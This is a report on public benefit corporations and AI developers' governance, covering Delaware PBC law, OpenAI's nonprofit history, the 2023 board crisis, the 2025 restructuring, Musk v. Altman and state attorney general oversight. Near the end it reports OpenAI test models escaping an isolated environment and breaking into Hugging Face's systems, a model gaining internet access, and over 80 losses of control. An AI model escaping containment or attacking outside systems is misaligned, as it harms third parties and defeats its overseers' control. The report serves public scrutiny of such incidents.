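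Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the whole case. The plaintiffs had conceded that the three directors were disinterested. They argued that the committee had not looked hard enough for better financing, which concerned only money, and Cook suggested that a plaintiff may have to show that PBC directors failed to inform themselves about all three interests they must balance. The plaintiffs also claimed that no balancing had taken place, but they raised this too late and gave no details. On the "sound judgment" condition, Cook required them to show something close to a giveaway, in which the company gets nothing in return, but MPower had received cash it urgently needed.

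In the first case of its kind, investors complained about their returns, and the balancing rules helped the directors defeat them. A shareholder who thought a PBC had neglected its public purpose would face the same tests, but could prepare better by using the right to inspect the company's records before suing. Cook repeatedly noted that the MPower shareholders had not done so. Glover and Korn warn against reading too much into a ruling on a weak complaint, and a higher court may yet review that ruling.

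### What Twitter's directors could have considered

Cook's ruling is also relevant to Gadinis's example of Musk's very high bid for Twitter. Under *Revlon*, a 1986 precedent, directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, explain that PBC directors cannot make this their sole aim, because the statute requires them to balance it against the other two interests.

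If Twitter had been a PBC in 2022, its directors could have weighed the money Musk offered against the interests of users, employees and advertisers. They could also have considered the public benefit named in its charter, such as open and civil debate. If they doubted that Musk would run the site fairly, they could have rejected his offer for that reason or sold to a lower bidder.

The directors would also have been free to accept the offer once they had considered its effect on users. It is hard to imagine a court finding that nobody of sound judgment would accept so high a price. Although the public benefit form would have protected directors who wanted to refuse, it would have done little for users if the directors wanted to sell.

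Even if Twitter had been a PBC and its board had refused Musk's offer, the refusal might not have lasted. Shareholders could have elected directors who favoured the sale, and once Musk owned the company, he could have ended its PBC status, as xAI did under his control. Dammann warns that a PBC whose managers sacrifice substantial profits becomes an obvious target for a hostile buyer, who can take control, abandon the public purpose and sell at a gain.

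### Getting in and out

Delaware originally required an existing company to get the approval of 90 percent of its shares to become a PBC. The legislature cut this to two-thirds in 2015 and to a simple majority in July 2020. A simple majority is now also enough to leave PBC status, which had taken two-thirds, according to Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). The legislature also abolished a special right that let shareholders who opposed conversion into a PBC have a court value their shares and receive that sum in cash. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status as Welcoming* (2020) describes Delaware after these changes as "the most friendly jurisdiction" for companies that want to form or become PBCs.

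Making it easy to become a PBC probably led more companies to do so, but a company's commitment to public benefit is less credible when it can easily give up that status. The board must propose the change before shareholders vote on it, but by default shareholders can remove directors who refuse to propose it. Customers or employees who trusted the company because it was a PBC have no vote on whether it remains one.

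A company can deal with this by writing a higher voting threshold into its charter. Dammann read the charters of all nineteen PBCs that had traded on US stock markets by the end of 2023, excluding one shell company that had no business yet. Only four required more than a simple majority to drop the PBC status or change the public benefit. Thirteen of the other fifteen protected other parts of the charter this way, so their lawyers knew how to make a clause hard to remove but did not do it for the public purpose.

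Dammann's charitable explanation is that most of the law firms had handled only one such listing. The more experienced firms tended to produce stronger commitments, so later charters may improve. Nine of the nineteen companies had dual-class shares, which can also protect a mission, but only as long as the founders who hold the votes care about it.

### How listed companies have fared

In 2017, Laureate Education, a university operator, became the first PBC to go public. Only seventeen were listed at the end of 2023. Weil's *Delaware public benefit corporations no duty to maximize value* puts the number at nearly two dozen for 2026, including companies about to list. Ortutay notes that those already listed are all much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI.

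Investors have been willing to back public benefit corporations (PBCs). Vital Farms, an egg company, sold $204 million of shares when it listed in 2020, according to National Law Review. Veeva Systems, which makes software for the drug industry, had been listed as an ordinary company since 2013 and became a PBC in 2021. FT Moral Money Forum's *Stakeholders Incorporated* names the large fund managers BlackRock and State Street among the shareholders that supported the change. Their support is hard to interpret, because they may have valued the public purpose or expected the new status to change very little.

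The insurer Lemonade and the glasses retailer Warby Parker both lost most of their market value between their highs in 2021 and the end of 2022. So did many ordinary technology companies that had listed in the same boom, which makes it difficult to blame the public benefit corporation form.

Their charitable work is weak evidence of what the PBC form can do, because it also helps them sell. Lemonade gives some of its unclaimed premiums to charities that its customers choose, and Warby Parker distributes a pair of glasses to someone in need for each pair it sells. An ordinary company could do the same as marketing. Dammann argues that a PBC is unnecessary when profit and public purpose coincide. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". None of these companies has faced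 anything like the choice between releasing a dangerous product and letting a rival get ahead.

Dammann also compared the seventeen PBCs that had enough financial data with ordinary Delaware companies, matching each PBC to twenty companies of similar size that had been listed for the same number of years. The PBCs paid lower dividends relative to their assets and carried less debt. One would expect this of managers who wanted money available for purposes other than profit, though Dammann calls the explanation conjectural. The figures also come from each company's first year on the market as a PBC, so they may show what sort of company chooses the form, before the form has had time to change anything.

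Ratings of the companies' environmental, social and governance records come closer to measuring conduct. Dammann found no statistically significant difference in these ratings between PBCs and ordinary companies, but the sample had so few PBCs that a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. Sixteen of the nineteen PBCs had obtained certification, for themselves or a subsidiary, from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental performance. Because certification is voluntary, this suggests that most of them wanted at least to be seen as different from ordinary companies.

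Private companies are harder to study because states do not count PBCs separately. *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), by Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon, studied 295 Delaware PBCs that had received investment between 2013 and 2019. It found that venture capital funds had put more than $2.5 billion into them, much of it from leading mainstream funds. Critics of the form fear "purpose washing", in which a company adopts the label for public relations and carries on as before. The funding figures are consistent with that suspicion, but equally consistent with investors believing that a public purpose is good for business.

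### Lévesque's comparison of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Lévesque's study, which the AI Now Institute published in November 2026, compared the corporate structures of three AI developers with what the companies did under them. Alphabet is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, then added a business that capped investors' profits, and is now a PBC controlled by a nonprofit. Anthropic combines a PBC with a trust. If structure made much difference, the three would probably settle conflicts between mission and money differently.

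In Lévesque's reading, the companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market", and financial interests prevail when they conflict with the mission. The explanation is that training and running AI systems costs so much that developers remain dependent on outside capital. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

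Lévesque (2026), an advance summary in *Coming Soon*, predicts that the incentive to put mission above profit will weaken further as developers go public. Lévesque also sees some advantages in a listing, because it opens the way to shareholder activism, brings stricter accountability under securities law, and greatly lowers the threshold for balancing suits.

Three companies are a small sample, and they differ in far more than legal form. Google had a hugely profitable advertising business long before it had DeepMind, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to find investors. Their founders also hold different views about risk. All three compete for the same customers and staff, and this could make them behave alike even if each structure had some effect. The result might be equally bad for the public, but the remedy would differ, because better charters would do little about competition, while rules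 that bound every developer might help.

It is also unclear what the companies would have done under other structures. Anthropic may have behaved commercially and still have been more cautious than it would have been as an ordinary corporation. Such restraint is easy to miss because a product that directors quietly delay usually doesn't make the news. Commercial decisions can also be consistent with the mission. For example, a developer may raise money because it believes safety research requires the most capable models, though that reason also suits its commercial interests.

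*The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, by Andrew Muchin Goldblatt, a researcher at UCLA, takes a somewhat different view of OpenAI. According to the abstract on LexBlog, OpenAI's structure does create friction, but in response to the wrong events. Delaware's legislature designed the PBC for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, whereas OpenAI started with the purpose and used the form to legitimise profit. If Goldblatt is right, structure does affect conduct, but not the conduct it should.

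Evidence from three companies cannot establish Lévesque's broadest claim, that financial interests win every conflict, and one sufficiently costly decision in the mission's favour would refute it. The narrower claim, that corporate structure alone does not force developers to keep their promises, is much easier to defend. For the PBC, it follows almost directly from the statute, which leaves directors elected by shareholders to balance the competing interests. Anthropic and OpenAI did not rely on the PBC form alone.

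## OpenAI's nonprofit board, from 2015 to the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a company beneath it. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, the AI scientist Ilya Sutskever and several others founded it in 2015 as a charity that would build AGI for everyone's benefit. It had no shareholders to elect its directors, so they chose their own successors, and they owed their duties to the charity's mission.

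The founders expected donations to fund OpenAI. Musk, the main early donor, gave $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. But computing soon cost more than donors were likely to give. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) states that GPT-3 (2020) took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1 (2018). The founders also disagreed about who would be in charge. Musk wanted a controlling stake in any company they formed, and he left the board in February 2018.

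The most unusual promise in the Charter OpenAI published that year is to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. The aim was to avoid a last-minute race that left no time for safety precautions.

OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough and close enough to AGI, so no outsider could insist that it was time for OpenAI to step aside. The promise is still in the Charter, which state attorneys general made OpenAI's new company adopt in 2025. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding. Altman (2026) leaves it out of *Our principles* and expects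 only "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI projects. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

### How the profit cap worked

In March 2019 the board created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that could sell stakes to investors and give them to employees. The board controlled the company, and only a minority of directors could hold a stake at a time. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees also signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their returns, even if they lost their entire stake (OpenAI, 2019).

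The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. The University of Michigan invested $20 million. The Next Web found the university's stake listed in a trial exhibit with a "target redemption value" of $2 billion, which fits the 100-fold cap. If the stake had earned $5 billion, the university would have kept $2 billion and the nonprofit would have received $3 billion. If it had earned $1.5 billion, the university would have kept all of it.

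Later investors negotiated lower multiples on far larger sums. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, a digest of court filings, lists Microsoft's terms:

| Microsoft's investment | Cap | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (2019) | $20 billion | 20 |
| $2 billion (2021) | $12 billion | 6 |
| $10 billion (2023) | $60 billion | 6 |

Employees had a combined cap of $150 billion. With Microsoft's $92 billion, that meant $242 billion could go to investors and staff before the nonprofit received much of the excess. The $60 billion cap was also due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would more than double it after four increases and make it steadily less likely to limit payouts. The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. Its designers had that outcome in mind, since they expected a successful OpenAI to create "orders of magnitude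 more value" than it owed investors.

### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the nonprofit had six directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning. He testified in 2026 that the directors should have called Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, first. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman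 feud* reports that he could not get clear answers from them afterwards.

Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to take Altman back. McCauley testified that directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and saying, "There's been an evil coup." The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed at the trial that the directors also discussed a proposal to merge with Anthropic. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft.

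On Monday 20 November, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* reports that over 750 people signed, out of a staff of about 770. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new members joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

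The directors' reasons became much clearer in 2026, when several of them testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever, who had spent about a year gathering evidence, confirmed writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that included resistance to oversight. Toner had found out about ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. According to The Next Web, McCauley described an incident in which Altman falsely claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the GPT-4 Turbo model to launch in India without review by the company's safety board.

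Altman denied being dishonest. The former directors had their own decision to defend, so the evidence of Murati, who had worked closely with Altman, probably counts for more than theirs. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her as saying that he told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite". Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documents behind the dismissal. But while Murati privately supported the board's decision, she was also in touch with Altman about his possible return, so the directors could not count on the person they had put in charge.

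### Why the board could not make its decision hold

Nobody disputed that the directors could dismiss Altman, but they needed employees and computing power to run OpenAI without him. Microsoft was offering the employees jobs, and it also had rights to OpenAI's technology. At the trial, Nadella was asked about an old boast that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". He replied that the boast was about the technology, and that Microsoft would still have had a position in that technology if OpenAI had collapsed.

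The staff could therefore have carried on much the same work at a company with no charitable mission. Their threat to leave was very effective because the directors were supposed to care about what happened to the technology. A board that cared only about its legal powers could have let them leave. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

On one reading, people with money at stake overrode OpenAI's mission. Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion. Stakes in the company have since grown. Sutskever put his at about $7 billion in May 2026, and Brockman's was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Jurors saw texts in which Nadella and Altman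 discussed who might join the new board, though Nadella denied pressing for Altman's reinstatement.

Later events lend this reading some support. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, told the court that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. By the end of 2024, OpenAI was closing Campbell's team and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

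On the other reading, the directors caused the revolt. They asked several hundred people to accept the loss of a popular leader, and perhaps of a great deal of money, without telling them why and without having settled on a successor. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, concluded that the old board had the discretion to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it. OpenAI calls the claim that employees acted for money "outrageous" and unsupported.

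It is hard to infer people's motives from their signatures on the letter. Campbell signed for fear that colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which seemed even less likely to be devoted to safety. Other signers wanted to sell their shares, and nobody can now say how many people had each motive.

The testimony suggests that the board had some grounds for dismissing Altman. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, said that no nonprofit board should accept a chief executive who withholds reliable information from it. But the directors handled the dismissal badly, and their silence left employees to judge it without the evidence. The directors gave way because OpenAI was about to lose its staff, not because anyone had shown them that they were wrong about Altman. With better preparation they might have kept more of the staff,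 but they would still have faced an investor that could hire the rest and keep using OpenAI's technology.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

According to Ithildin's digest, Altman shared plans with Microsoft in February 2022 to change OpenAI's structure, and one aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". The later attempt to do this was therefore not simply a reaction to his dismissal by the board in November 2023, although the dismissal can't have increased investors' support for nonprofit control.

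Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Press reports valued the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, or between 9 and 19 percent of the company.

OpenAI justified the plan by its need for capital. It told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its unusual structure, and that those who did invest had made near-term changes a condition. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, recent investors could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI missed deadlines for ending nonprofit control. OpenAI also argued that if it ran short of capital, companies with no charitable purpose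 would build AGI first.

Opponents replied that control was the charity's most important asset. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and Not For Private Gain published its open letter the same month. Former employees called the existing structure a "fundamental safeguard" in a court filing. A grant to a hospital may do a lot of good, but it doesn't make an unsafe model safer. Musk had also bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, more than three times the reported $30 billion value of its proposed stake. He owned a rival company and so was not a neutral appraiser, but his bid made the reported value look low.

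OpenAI changed its restructuring plan on 5 May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit would keep control of the new company, but OpenAI would still remove the profit caps. Altman wrote in a letter to employees (OpenAI, 2025) that the caps "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many successful AGI companies.

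If he is right that competition will hold profits down, OpenAI will probably never reach the caps, and keeping them would cost investors very little. Removing them matters most if one or a few companies earn vast sums from AGI. Investors may simply have wanted ordinary shares they could understand and sell, which OpenAI also gave as a reason.

### What the nonprofit kept and what it gave up

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, at closing the Foundation held 26 percent (worth about $130 billion), Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held 47 percent.

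The Foundation holds only 26 percent of OpenAI Group, but it controls the company through special voting rights that no other shareholder has. These let it appoint every director and replace any of them at any time. Not For Private Gain found in the certificate of incorporation that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, although Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the power to remove directors as the Foundation's alone. Investors could use this vote to punish a director who had put the mission ahead of their returns, but they cannot choose the replacement.

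The two boards were also nearly identical. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI agreed that a second director would leave the company's board within a year. The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but its board would mostly be deciding whether to dismiss its own members.

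OpenAI never published the total of its profit caps, so nobody outside can work out exactly what the nonprofit gave up by losing them. Suppose the caps had added up to $1 trillion by 2025. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1.2 trillion, the old structure would give the nonprofit the last $200 billion, while a 26 percent share would give it $312 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the old structure and $1.3 trillion under the new one. The two come out level at about $1.35 trillion. (This leaves out the nonprofit's small capped stake, reportedly about 2 percent, and any later sale of shares that diluted the 26 percent.)

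The restructuring left the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does moderately well and worse off if it does spectacularly well, which is the outcome the profit cap was designed for. To offset some of that loss, the Foundation received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the deadline gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution. The old claim on excess profits also rewarded enormous success, but it had no deadline.

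Some critics thought the nonprofit received too little. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, cited in Transformer, argued that a fair exchange would have left it with more than half the company. Schizer testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in both the 2023 Microsoft deal and the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return, though his opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove their version of events. OpenAI answers that the board took independent financial advice and that the Foundation is now extraordinarily rich. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether a lack of money kept it from pursuing any part of its mission, Schizer replied that it could have had more.

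The nonprofit also lost the right to withhold AGI from Microsoft, which is harder to price. Under the old arrangement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, which OpenAI had reserved for the nonprofit to govern. The board could in principle have decided that it was safest not to sell AGI. Microsoft's access now includes AGI and runs through 2032.

### *Musk v. Altman*

In his 2024 lawsuit, Musk argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use the money for its original purpose. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaking that trust to enrich themselves, with Microsoft's help. He wanted both men removed and as much as $150 billion returned to the nonprofit. Musk claimed to be acting for the charity, but he owned a competitor of OpenAI that stood to gain if he won.

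In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring because whether a trust existed at all "remains a toss-up", as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she let the case go to trial. The evidence included Brockman's private notes. After assuring Musk in November 2017 that he was committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI's lawyers pointed to evidence that Musk himself had considered a for-profit OpenAI, provided he controlled it.

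The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took about two hours to find, unanimously, that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reports that he had three years to bring the claims, so he would have needed to sue well before 2024 over the capped-profit company, which OpenAI had announced in 2019. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed with its finding and dismissed the claims at once. According to DW, Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact.

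The jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether the nonprofit had received a fair price in the 2025 restructuring. Gonzalez Rogers had limited what lawyers could ask about the restructuring because it took place after Musk sued.

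## State attorneys general acting for the public: OpenAI since October 2025

Before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring closed, the attorneys general of Delaware and California examined whether it was fair to OpenAI's nonprofit. Each allowed the restructuring to proceed on conditions that OpenAI still has to meet.

### Why an attorney general can speak for the public

A charity has no shareholders, and the people it exists to help are often too many and too scattered to go to court. If its directors sold its property cheaply to their friends, there might be nobody with both the right and the motive to sue. American states give the job of suing in such cases to the attorney general, the state's chief law officer. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general used this power to stop a charitable trust from selling the Hershey chocolate company.

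OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in San Francisco, so the attorneys general of both Delaware and California supervise it. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". A California statute gives that state's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. The statute also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.

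Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. She worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. After OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, they negotiated the details. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection the next day. The two documents contain largely the same demands. Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition that had opposed the original plan, counts twenty concessions.

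The memorandum has some legal force. The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI agreed that disputes under it go to the San Francisco Superior Court and that it ends only if both sides consent in writing. Bonta's promise not to object holds only if OpenAI gave his office accurate information and left out nothing material. But the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, and its only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit.

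### Safety decisions and the power to halt a release

The most important condition, set out in clause 8 of the memorandum and matched in Delaware, requires the directors of OpenAI Group PBC to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not shareholders' financial interests. If extra testing would reduce sales, an ordinary PBC's board can give that loss whatever weight it likes, but OpenAI's directors must ignore it and consider which choice makes AGI more likely to benefit humanity.

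The rule is strict, but it is hard to tell whether directors follow it. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety or security issue, so directors might treat a launch date as a purely commercial matter. OpenAI also argues that companies with no charitable purpose might otherwise build AGI first, and a director who accepts this argument can approve a hasty release for the mission's sake. Outsiders would be unable to distinguish that decision from one made for money.

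The Safety and Security Committee is supposed to make the rule effective. It began in May 2024 with four directors, including Altman, and could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI (2024)). By that September Altman had left the committee, and OpenAI announced that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns.

The attorneys general made this arrangement harder to undo. The committee must belong to the nonprofit, and a contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before any material change to these powers. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all board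 meetings, and receives the information directors regularly receive as well as any other safety information they get.

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay of models. He said its requests for information had held up a release on many other occasions, and that the company had never pushed back.

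Kolter was under oath, so his testimony is fairly good evidence that the committee does something. But the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The committee had its power for a year before the restructuring, so one or both delays may have come before the memorandum. The lack of resistance may mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for a delay they had much reason to resist.

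In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had taken about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

Not For Private Gain lists several points at which OpenAI could have prevented the attack. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to its tests, but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July after repairing a server that the models had crashed. The committee's remit includes developing models as well as releasing them, so it covered these decisions. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about them. The delays Kolter described all concerned releases, and a committee that mainly looks at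 models shortly before launch can easily miss harm they do during testing.

OpenAI did slow down afterwards. On 18 August it announced that it was pausing some training and evaluation because its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattack skills in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous models. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

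It's unclear what part the committee played in either pause. It could have demanded the pauses, approved them or heard about them later. Not For Private Gain attributes the August pause to "the company". If managers chose to pause on their own, that is to their credit, but we still wouldn't know whether the committee could have stopped them if they had wanted to continue.

Astra came out in early September. The committee had the final say on its release, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). Kolter, who had the clearest duty to judge the company's safety work, had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them.

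### Two boards with nine directors in common

The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have a second Foundation director who, like Kolter, did not also sit on the company's board. In July 2026 it instead added the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. On 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee.

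Christiano is a prominent alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021. While there, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models on people's judgements. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Choosing him suggests that OpenAI was not just looking for a compliant director.

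Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition, which asked for at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board, but it may not meet California's. California's clause 14 refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair, which could mean that someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025 had to leave the company's board. OpenAI instead left all the overlapping directors in place. OpenAI Report Card, a critical website that reviewed the deal's first year, accepts that the appointment satisfied the requirement, and Bonta does not appear to have objected.

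Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors therefore still serve on both boards. OpenAI must train these directors every year on their separate duties to each board. Outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer provide the training.

A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, which excludes employees and anyone with an interest that could compromise their judgement. But the company's board decides who qualifies. Vélez and Vince both run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI Report Card adds that the board's chair, Bret Taylor, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. It also lists a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. Several of the people who must disregard shareholders' interests on safety therefore have business interests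 that could also influence them, though none of this proves that anyone made a bad decision.

The committee may also lack staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The nonprofit still had no chief executive in September 2026. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

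According to OpenAI Report Card, the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly, and OpenAI's record over the year suggests that the Foundation may not have done so. The memorandum's text is less definite. Clause 13 obliges the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the people and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So the committee could probably have a team of engineers if the Foundation's board insisted on one. But the clause does not require the board to insist, and nine board members are also directors of the company that would bear the cost.

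### What the attorneys general get to know

The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a cut in its own special voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. If the notice omits material facts, it does not count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts to study major transactions at the nonprofit's expense.

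These terms give the state three weeks' notice but no veto. To stop a deal, the attorney general would need to persuade a court, and three weeks is very short compared with the year Jennings spent on the 2025 restructuring. The notice matters because clause 2 leaves the nonprofit's board free to give up its special shares, and with them control of the company. OpenAI was reportedly planning to list on the stock market in 2027 or sooner, and investors might well press the board to give up those shares.

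The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain published its review in September 2026, and the first was due around the end of October. The group wanted the report to cover when the safety committee had used its powers, what the company had told the committee about the summer's incidents, and whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

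Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. OpenAI must provide "timely information" for these meetings. Their frequency and content are secret, which may encourage frankness but leaves outsiders to guess whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments. Not For Private Gain reviewed the twenty commitments and rated five as met and eight as "presumed compliant", generally because it had seen no sign of a breach. It rated three as potentially breached, including the mission-only rule, and could not give a clear answer on the other four.

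### California's suit against the Foundation and the company

California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta did not base the suit on charity law, so he could bring the same claims against a developer that had never been a charity.

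The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, missed or ignored signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. It describes the attack on Hugging Face as "entirely foreseeable" and attributes it to a culture that put growth before safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

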